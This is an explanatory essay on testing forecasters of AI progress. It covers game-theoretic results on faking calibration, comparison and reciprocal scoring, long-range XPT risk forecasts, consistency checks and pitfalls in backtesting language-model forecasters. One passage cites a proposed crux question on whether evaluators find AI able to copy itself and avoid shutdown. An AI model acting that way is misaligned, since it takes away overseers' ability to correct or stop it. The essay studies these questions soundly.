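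The forecasts that had reached their deadlines also proved too low more often than too high, but by less. Two of the largest errors were about revenue. These results support the claim that forecasters somewhat underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026, which is weaker than Todd's claim. Many more forecasts come due on 31 December 2026, including Todd's high forecast of AI companies' revenue.

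## Track records that a forecaster without knowledge could earn

Once the outcomes of those forecasts are known, some forecasters will be able to show that about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happened. Someone who knows nothing about AI could achieve the same record, so it doesn't by itself show that a forecaster understands AI.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, consider weather that alternates between rainy and sunny days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before every rainy day and 0% before every sunny one. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, even though the second hasn't noticed the pattern. Their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

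A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated only if it rains on half the days. But with other methods, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can stay calibrated however it turns out.

### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

Calibration seems a reasonable test because, as Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a forecaster who knows the true process will pass it. Suppose someone states the true probability of rain every day, given all the weather so far. In the long run, it will rain on about 30% of the days for which they said 30%, and the same holds for every other forecast they keep using. The days don't have to be independent, and the chance of rain can change in any way from day to day.

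A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test, which makes the test less useful. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses forecasts at random in the right way will be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. Even an opponent who controlled the weather and knew the method couldn't prevent this without also knowing each random choice in advance. The randomness is necessary because, as Oakes (1985) showed, any fixed forecasting rule is miscalibrated for some weather process. For example, it might rain whenever the rule gives rain less than a 50% chance and stay dry otherwise.

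Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, describes a version with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. With forecasts this coarse, calibration requires only that it rains on at least half of the 75% days and at most half of the 25% days. The forecaster keeps track of two errors. The shortfall is how many more rainy days the 75% group would need to reach half, and the excess is how many rainy days the 25% group has above half. If there is no shortfall, the forecaster says 75%. If there is no excess, they say 25%. If there are both, they say 25% with probability

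shortfall/(shortfall + excess)

and 75% otherwise.

Suppose that after 100 days the forecaster has said 75% on 40 days, of which 16 were rainy, and 25% on 60 days, of which 36 were rainy. Measured against half the days in each group, the shortfall is 4 and the excess is 6, so the forecaster says 25% the next day with a probability of 40%. The sum of the squared errors is now 4² + 6² = 52. The table shows the sum after the next day.

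| Next day | If they say 25% (40% chance) | If they say 75% (60% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 58.25 | 48.25 | 52.25 |
| No rain | 46.25 | 56.25 | 52.25 |

The average is the same in both rows, so whatever the weather, the sum grows by at most 0.25 a day on average. After 10,000 days, the expected sum is at most 2,500, which corresponds to an error of about 50 days, or 0.5% of the total. The forecaster has used only their own record. Foster and Vohra's result also covers finer forecasts, which can be calibrated as closely as the forecaster likes.

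Calibrated forecasts are still useful. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that people who act on them have no regret, in the sense that no other single action would have served them better across all the days with the same forecast. But a forecast of 50% every day doesn't tell people which days to take an umbrella, as correct forecasts of 100% and 0% would. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by the Brier score, which also rewards discrimination, instead of by calibration alone.

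### The general theorem

Ignorant forecasters can pass many tests besides calibration. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved this for a much broader class of tests, in which the tester reaches a verdict by a fixed date. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extended the result to tests without such a date.

In the model, one yes/no event resolves in each period. A theory gives the probability of a yes in the next period after every possible history, including those that never happen. A test is a rule, fixed in advance, for when to reject each theory.

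The test has to be fair to true experts. If a forecaster announces the process that really produces the outcomes, the tester must be unlikely to reject them, whatever that process is. Writing P_f for probability when theory f is true, the condition is

P_f(the tester rejects f) ≤ ε for every theory f

where ε is a small number such as 0.05.

The tester must also decide using only the outcomes so far and the probabilities the theory gave for periods up to that point. Every test that uses only the forecasts made along the history that occurred meets this condition. A test can also use the theory's forecasts for other histories of the same length and still meet it, but a test that uses forecasts for later periods does not. Finally, the forecaster must know the test before choosing a theory, or at least know the probability that the tester will pick each test.

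Under these conditions, an ignorant forecaster can choose a theory at random in a way that keeps the probability of rejection at or below ε + δ on every possible history, however much data the tester collects. The forecaster can make δ as small as they like.

The proof uses a game between the forecaster and an opponent, called Nature, who picks the outcomes. The forecaster wins if the tester never rejects the forecaster's theory. Suppose first that Nature must reveal its plan, which may include random choices, before the forecaster announces anything. The forecaster can then announce Nature's probabilities. Because the test is fair to true experts, the forecaster wins with probability at least 1 − ε.

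Now suppose the forecaster has to commit first. According to the minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, players who can randomise lose nothing by committing first, provided the game meets certain technical conditions. The forecaster therefore has a single way of choosing a theory at random that wins with a probability of almost 1 − ε against every plan Nature could have. Some of those plans fix one history from beginning to end, so even a forecaster who knows nothing is likely to pass whichever history occurs. This result depends on the test's guarantee that true experts are likely to pass.

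One of the technical conditions requires the limit on what the tester can use. A tester who rejects a theory at some date must also reject every theory that has made the same predictions up to then. Without this rule, two theories that agree for a million periods could still receive different verdicts on the first day, and the minimax theorem might not apply.

The theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but finding one isn't always easy. It is easy in a case from *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019), where a tester passes anyone who gives the actual history a higher probability than some baseline does. Suppose there are ten yes/no questions and the baseline gives 50% to each, so each of the 1,024 possible histories has a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster picks one history at random, gives it a probability of zero and gives each of the others 1/1,023. They beat the baseline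 unless the history they picked occurs, so they pass with a probability of 99.9%. But their likelihood ratio against the baseline is only 1.001, so a tester who checked its size would find almost no evidence of knowledge.

Keeping the test secret offers some protection against a forecaster without knowledge, because Olszewski and Sandroni show that no method of choosing a theory at random can pass all fair tests at once. Secrecy offers less protection if the forecaster knows the tester uses some form of calibration, because *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster can pass any list of calibration tests at once, even an infinite list.

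### Asking about histories that did not happen

A test can be harder to pass without knowledge if forecasters must state their whole theory in advance. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test of this kind that is unlikely to fail a true expert and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing.

Pomatto explains the idea with a series of swans, each white or black. Any theory gives some probability to the event that the first n swans are white and a black one appears later. This probability approaches zero as n grows. For each theory, the tester picks an n that makes the probability less than 1%, and rejects the theory if the event happens. A true expert therefore has less than a 1% chance of rejection. An ignorant forecaster can choose a theory at random, but some large number N will almost certainly exceed the n for that theory. If the first N swans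 are white and the next is black, the tester will almost certainly reject the forecaster.

The first problem is time, because the forecaster can choose theories for which N is enormous. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, proved that under any test that is fair to true experts, an ignorant forecaster can avoid rejection for any chosen number of periods, which for an AI forecaster could cover the rest of their career. Olszewski and Sandroni also proved that, for any probability distribution over histories, the forecaster can arrange to pass on nearly all the histories it makes likely.

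A whole theory is also very long. For ten yes/no questions that resolve one after another, it contains 1,023 probabilities, one for each situation in which the forecaster might have to answer. For the 38 resolved questions of the XPT, it would contain about 275 billion.

### Assuming more about the world

The tester can instead rule out some processes in advance. For example, they might assume that every event in a series is independent and has the same unknown chance of happening. A forecaster then has to name that chance, which an ignorant one can't know. But as Olszewski and Sandroni point out, a tester who knows this much can estimate the chance from the outcomes and doesn't need the forecaster.

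The test also stops working if the tester lets forecasters be unsure of the chance. A forecaster could then say, for example, that the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and update as the outcomes arrive. This enlarges the permitted class to all processes in which reordering the outcomes doesn't change their probability. Olszewski and Sandroni show that an ignorant forecaster can again avoid rejection for as long as they choose.

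Pomatto found the exact condition under which testing works for a class of permitted processes. An outsider must be able to spread their belief over those processes so that the resulting forecasts are very different from those of every permitted process. The tester can then require forecasters to give the actual history a higher probability than the outsider does. Pomatto also proved that, for a given amount of data and a given risk of rejecting a true expert, some test of this kind is at least as hard to game as any other.

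Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, assume that an expert could learn enough from the data to predict later frequencies precisely. Their tester asks the expert to name a deadline for making such a prediction. An expert who knows the process passes, but an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing.

Under any of these assumptions, a true expert fails if the world doesn't fit them. If a tester in early 2024 had allowed only smooth trends in AI benchmark scores, they would have rejected anyone who foresaw the jump that came with OpenAI's o3. Stewart accepts a milder version of this problem. His tester starts with beliefs about which processes are likely, and true experts may fail with a small probability under those beliefs.

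### Comparing forecasters

A tester who rejects a lone expert must rely on someone else or on their own untested judgement. In *On Comparison Of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) therefore ask which of two forecasters is better informed instead of whether one of them is right.

A forecaster's ignorance is much easier to detect when there is a rival to compare them with. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one of which lands heads 10% of the time and the other 90%. A forecaster who doesn't know which coin was picked can reasonably give heads a 50% chance on the first toss, and the outcomes wouldn't show that they could have known more. But a rival who knows the coin will say 10% or 90% from the start, and will probably have a better score within a few tosses.

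*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends the calibration test to several forecasters. Suppose one gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. The tester collects all the periods with this pair of forecasts and checks how often unemployment rose. The frequency can't match both forecasts, so if the pair recurs often enough, at least one forecaster will fail. The tester repeats this for every other pair of forecasts. A true expert always passes this "cross-calibration" test in the long run, whatever the others do. If a true expert takes part, an ignorant forecaster fails under all but a small set of processes, where "small" has a technical meaning that doesn't imply improbable.

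Even if no true expert takes part, a stricter version of the test can prevent two ignorant forecasters from both passing on most histories. But it sometimes rejects true experts, and it works only if the forecasters don't coordinate their random choices. Cross-calibration also needs a lot of data. Two forecasters who round to ten levels can produce 100 different pairs of forecasts, and three can produce 1,000 combinations, so most groups would be empty in a tournament with 38 resolved questions.

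A likelihood ratio uses the data more efficiently because it combines all the questions into one number. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, choose whichever of two forecasters gave the outcomes the higher probability. If one forecaster knows the true process, the test identifies that forecaster within a fixed time, to any desired degree of confidence, unless the other's forecasts are nearly the same. The tester needs only the forecasts the two actually made. But the test still picks one of them if neither knows the true process.

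Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, give each forecaster a share of trust. If forecaster A gave the whole history a probability a, and forecaster B gave it b, A's share is

a/(a + b)

which is the share from Bayes' theorem for someone who trusted them equally at the start. Suppose it rains on the first day, after A said 100% and B said 60%, and they agree on every later day. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test would simply choose A. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's gives A 62.5%, and the share never changes because the two never disagree again.

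They prove that comparing forecasters by likelihood ratio is essentially the only method that meets three requirements. It must not depend on who the forecasters are. Neither forecaster, judging by their own probabilities, should expect it to strongly favour the other by mistake. And if one forecaster thinks an event considerably more likely than the other does, there must be some chance that the method favours them when the event happens. The method still can't show that the leader is right. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 60% and one who always says 10% are both wrong, but after ten days with five rainy ones, the likelihood ratio favours the first by about 135 to 1.

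### What this means for AI forecasts

Forecasters of AI often couldn't use Foster and Vohra's method, because it requires them to learn each answer before making the next forecast. Participants in the XPT, for example, gave all their forecasts years before most of the answers were known. Forecasters of AI also have little reason to use the method, since the public rarely judges them by calibration alone and most of them have far too few resolved questions to show good calibration by any method.

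The lack of feedback affects true experts too. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, explain that forecasters can always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, they can expect it on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose 20 AI milestones all depend on the same breakthrough, and an expert correctly gives each a 50% chance. Either all 20 will happen or none will, so the expert will look badly calibrated either way. Poor calibration on a batch of related AI questions is therefore, like good calibration, only weak evidence of how much a forecaster knows.

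Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their calibration much more easily than by randomising. Suppose someone gave a 70% chance to each of ten AI milestones, and only four happened. They can add ten almost certain events, such as OpenAI releasing another model next year, and give each of those 70% as well. If all ten happen, 14 of the 20 events will have happened, exactly 70%. A reader who sees only a calibration chart would miss the problem, but the Brier score would reveal it, because each of the ten easy forecasts gets a penalty of 0.09 when an honest forecast would have got almost none.

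A better test compares forecasters on questions that someone else chose, using a proper score and a baseline fixed in advance. Like Pomatto's imaginary outsider, the baseline is a rival that nobody can accuse of gaming the test. One forecaster will always come first, even if all of them are ignorant, and the baseline gives some protection against mistaking that forecaster for a knowledgeable one. The size of the lead also matters, as the example of the ten questions shows. Questions on which the forecasters agree add nothing to the lead, so a tournament organiser who wants to find out whom to trust should favour questions on which they disagree.

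Asking for complete theories is impractical, but organisers can ask for a few conditional forecasts. A probability distribution over dates already implies some. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 50% chance by November 2027. If it hasn't arrived by January, and he has learned nothing else, his probability that it arrives by November should be 40/90, or about 44%. If he gives a very different number, readers can ask what he learned in the meantime.

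Readers can also correct a forecaster's calibration. Foster and Hart's method replaces each forecast with the share of earlier events that happened after the same forecast. If 30% of the events given a 10% chance have happened, the next 10% forecast becomes 30%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's calibration error, even if the process that produces the events keeps changing. It also preserves any ability the forecaster has to tell likely events from unlikely ones. But it requires many forecasts at each level. If the XPT's 38 resolved questions were spread evenly over ten levels, each correction would rest on about four outcomes, too few for it to be worth making.

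## Forecasts that resolve decades from now or never

The corrections and comparisons described so far all require outcomes. More outcomes from the XPT will be available in 2030 and 2050, but the tournament's most important questions are about what will happen by 2100. Some other forecasts will never have a usable outcome.

### Why the outcome may never come

The simplest obstacle is that the resolution date is far away. In the XPT, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Many of the participants will be dead before anyone can score those forecasts, and governments have to decide what to do about the risk long before then.

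Waiting won't settle forecasts of extinction either. If humanity survives to 2100, the likelihood ratio will favour the superforecasters by 99/94, or about 1.05. If it doesn't, the ratio would favour the experts by six, but nobody will be alive to calculate it. Forecasters paid for accuracy can collect only if humanity survives, so they would earn the most by forecasting 0%, whatever they believe. Lesser disasters can also be hard to confirm. In a later project, the institute counted a collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe only if it lasted at least a million years.

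A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, and it can't be scored if the condition fails. For example, the AI Futures Project forecasts dates for the Automated Coder on the condition that no one deliberately slows AI down, so if someone does, those dates can't be scored.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine someone forecasting US COVID-19 deaths with and without a government mask requirement. A severe outbreak would make the requirement more likely, so the forecaster could sensibly predict more deaths with it, even if they are sure that masks save lives. A forecaster might also expect more AI accidents if Congress passes a strict safety law, because accidents would help the law to pass. Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the government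 introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. That question is about the policy's effect, but the scenario it describes usually doesn't happen.

A forecast can also change the event it describes. If a warning about AI leads governments to prevent a disaster, the person who gave the warning will look wrong. Six worried participants in the institute's later project lowered their estimates of the risk from AI during the study. Three of them attributed this to growing attention to the risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. A forecaster can give separate probabilities for what happens if people heed the warning and if they ignore it, but only one of those probabilities can be checked against an outcome.

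### What became of old forecasts

Many long-range forecasts have already reached their target dates. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tried to find out how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He concluded that he could learn little from the old forecasts, partly because they were often worded too vaguely to judge, though he doesn't say how many were.

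Some long-range forecasts were precise. A forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A forecast from 1964 was vaguer, saying that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it only did well on IQ tests, or if it could beat people at chess. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so the forecast was right if chess is enough, but wrong on most other readings.

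Some precisely worded forecasts were still hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the sources Muehlhauser's researchers found had no figures for that exact year. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no baseline to show how hard the questions had been. Even for the best-known exercises, Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers had ever checked the answers.

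Muehlhauser describes one remedy for vagueness, in which forecasters predict what a judge named in advance will decide. The XPT, for example, asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. This gives the question a clear answer, but forecasters have to predict the judge's opinions as well as the technology, and the judge may die or refuse to answer.

One set of long-range forecasts avoided most of these problems. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The experts estimated which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, and those asked in 1997 also estimated which countries would change their borders.

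Tetlock and colleagues measured discrimination with a score called the AUC. If we pick at random one country that acquired nuclear weapons and one that didn't, the AUC is the chance that the forecaster gave the first a higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons at 25 years, and generalists scored 0.89. Border changes were harder to forecast, with a score of 0.86 even at five years.

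These scores show that some things are predictable 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. They note that nobody needed to be a genius to see that Pakistan was more likely to build a nuclear bomb than Ireland. The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, since halving every probability would leave it unchanged. AI has changed much faster than national borders, so a good score on borders is weak evidence that anyone can forecast AI in 2050.

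Tetlock and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the one history that happened. They rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, which increased the experts' lead over the generalists. When they instead assumed a nuclear war had occurred, the lead disappeared. This is a useful check on how fragile a ranking is, but someone has to decide which alternative histories were likely enough to matter.

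### Short-run accuracy

In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Trusting the people who have done best so far may therefore not help us choose between forecasts for 2100.

Short-run accuracy may still help in judging forecasts of 2100, because the institute compared accuracy with opinions about 2100 and nobody yet knows which opinions are right. The most accurate forecasters could disagree with one another about 2100 and still be better than average at forecasting it.

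The measure of accuracy was also noisy. Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes about 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The XPT had 38 questions, some of them related. Noise in the scores pulls correlations towards zero, so it could have hidden a weak one.

Other ways of choosing good forecasters can lead to a different answer. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that several forecasters with strong records in Scott Alexander's yearly contests thought AI more dangerous than the average superforecaster did, but conceded that the sample was small and hand-picked. The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would at least show whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over longer ones.

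### Early signs agreed in advance

People who disagree about 2100 can also look for an earlier event that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

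The median forecast of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end among worried participants, and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among sceptics. The gap probably didn't persist mainly through lack of understanding, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the earlier XPT, with rewards for good arguments, also barely moved either side.

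The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates for 2100 as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart, and the institute expected the answer to reduce that gap by about 5%, to about 21.5 points.

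The institute's examples show why the effect is so small. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 1% chance and a crux a 20% chance of resolving as yes. A yes would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 3.4%, and a no would lower it to 0.4%. The probability-weighted average is still 1%, as it should be for a rational forecaster. This question is unusually informative by the institute's measure, yet even a yes would leave the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe far below 20%.

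We can expect a crux to bring two people's estimates closer only if they also disagree about how likely the crux is. If they agreed on that, each would expect the other's estimate to stay the same on average. So the best cruxes are also questions on which one side will score better than the other in 2030.

Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were poor cruxes. The two sides already agreed that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Someone could therefore forecast benchmarks very well for years without giving either side much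 reason to change its mind.

Agreeing on cruxes in advance still makes forecasters easier to judge, because readers will be able to check in 2030 whether they changed their estimates as much as they had said they would. But a sceptic who makes the promised change may be wrong about 2100.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, a way to reward effort on questions that will never have an answer. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and their prize shrinks with the square of their error. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to work hard on the question itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer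 people can settle on without talking.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could settle on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one person always works hard and that the others know this. The others then have to do the same work to match that person's answer.

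They tested the incentive on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. They told one group that it would earn prizes for accuracy, and another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by a random draw. The table shows the median error in each group, in standard deviations from the control group's mean error, so lower is better.

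| What the prize rewarded | Median error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random draw) | −0.34 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Accuracy | −0.53 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups beat the control group. On a second measure, which used five points of each person's distribution, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better. But that measure isn't a proper score. It added up the squared distances from all five points to the outcome, so a forecaster would expect to do best by giving the same number five times.

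The experiment is good evidence that the incentive makes people try harder on short-term questions. It is weaker evidence about reciprocal scoring itself, because the participants predicted a separate expert panel instead of one another. For this reason, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the set-up as closer to a different method. The superforecasters on the panel also had good reason to be accurate because all ten questions had answers within weeks, a check that a panel forecasting 2100 would not have.

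In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the full method to estimate how 13 policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. Two teams of skilled forecasters ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their forecasts of total deaths without any change in policy were too low for both years.

| Year | Median forecast of deaths | Reported deaths |
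|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,000 | 317,000 by late September |

Agreement between independent teams is limited evidence of accuracy. The teams had read the same models and news stories, and reciprocal scoring gives people no reason to correct a mistake they expect others to share. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said that what they reported had sometimes differed from their exact belief, though usually not by much.

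Suppose the XPT had scored forecasts of AI winning an Olympiad gold medal by their squared distance from the superforecasters' 2.3%. Someone who believed the chance was 50% would have had a penalty of 0.23 for reporting 50% and none for reporting 2.3%. Once AI won the medal, the honest forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and the strategic one 0.95.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to share a bias. That may be true on average, but the XPT's superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks. The possibility of a shared bias also makes it hard to interpret the XPT's finding that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. They may have had a better understanding of the risks, or just of the other participants.

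### Looking for contradictions

Even a forecast that never resolves can contradict the forecaster's other forecasts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test for this with ten rules of probability. One of them applies to conditional forecasts:

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all office work by 2040, a 40% chance of mass unemployment if it can, and a 10% chance of both. The last figure should be 20%, the product of the first two.

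If the forecaster is willing to bet at these probabilities, a trader can make a certain profit. The trader pays the forecaster $10 for a ticket worth $100 if AI becomes able to do all office work and there is mass unemployment. The trader also sells the forecaster two tickets. The first costs $40 and pays $100 if there is mass unemployment, but is refunded if AI never becomes able to do all office work. The second costs $20 and pays $40 if AI does become able to do it.

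| What happens | Ticket on both | Ticket with refund | Ticket on AI's ability | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work, mass unemployment | +$90 | −$60 | −$20 | +$10 |
| AI can do the work, no mass unemployment | −$10 | +$40 | −$20 | +$10 |
| AI can't do the work | −$10 | $0 | +$20 | +$10 |

The trader wins $10 in every case, so at least one of the three probabilities must be wrong. We can know this today, even if AI never meets the condition. But the check doesn't show which of the three to change.

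Other rules relate forecasts for different periods. If the chance of an event is f in each year that it hasn't yet happened, the chance that it happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war comes to 63.4% over a century, although many people would guess either 100% or something close to 1%. A forecaster whose long-term forecast is far from what the formula gives for their yearly forecast needs to explain why the yearly risk would change.

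A forecaster should also give the same answer however the question is worded. In a survey of the public connected with the XPT, people gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. A reader of the institute's announcement put the difference at about six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters. If it isn't weaker, the choice of format matters more than the difference between 6% and 1%.

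Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate by comparing the inconsistency of language models from 2024 with their Brier scores on resolved questions. For the conditional rule above, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles, so the less consistent models were also less accurate. The rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% was a much weaker guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 respectively.

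These correlations probably exist partly because better models are better at both tasks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts passed more of the checks used in the adjustment but didn't become reliably more accurate. A forecaster who always says 50% also passes several of the checks. Passing them is therefore only a weak reason to trust someone's forecasts, though failing them is a good reason for doubt. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 sets of related questions that resolve by 2028, which should let researchers test whether the correlation holds over a longer period.

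### Testing a method on the past

Backtesting evaluates a forecasting method without waiting for the future. It applies the method to data available at some earlier date and scores the forecast against what happened next. For example, someone could extend the trend in AI benchmark scores up to 2022 and compare the result with the scores for 2025. The rule "the trend continues" contains no information about 2025, but the person who chose the starting date and the type of curve may already know which choices predict the 2025 scores well.

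Researchers can test a language model's forecasts on past events that happened after its training cut-off. This seems cleaner than testing a person on past events, because the model might have no information about what happened. However, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information still gets into such tests.

Testing a model only on questions that have already resolved can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 asks a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. Questions with distant deadlines often reveal a yes in the same way, because only a yes can resolve them early. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test, and at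 least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced from the fact that they had resolved.

Researchers who write questions from news reports after the events create a different clue to the answers. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. On one set of such questions, even simple programs could pick the right answer more than 80% of the time.

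Many forecasting systems also search the web, and limiting the search to old pages doesn't reliably keep out later information. Websites update pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using newer data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

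A model's stated training cut-off may be wrong. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cut-off for a version of GPT-4o, which normally responded that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November and gave the correct date. They accept that this might have been a guess, because newspapers had been discussing a possible meeting since October. A model may also have seen good human forecasts of the event, which it could copy without any forecasting skill.

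Researchers can avoid much of this by using only questions that could have resolved either yes or no by now, and by testing only on events after the model's public release. But the second precaution leaves only a month of events for testing a model released last month, so testing it on longer forecasts means waiting, as with any other forecaster.

Backtests also have only one set of outcomes to score against. A researcher can run a model a thousand times on the same questions, which averages out the randomness in its answers but not the luck in the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts made in 2023 about US politics in 2025, where many outcomes depend on the 2024 presidential election. A model that treats one candidate's victory as certain has about a 50% chance of an excellent score, while a model that allows for both results will do moderately well either way. If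 researchers compare many models, an overconfident one that picked the right candidate will probably come first.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing each model on several separate periods, so that no single event determines all the results. This helps, but the periods still come from the same past. A method that did well on AI from 2020 to 2026 may have done so because it predicted rapid progress, and no backtest can show how it would have done if progress had stalled. Backtests also can't include human extinction, because no one would be alive to run them.
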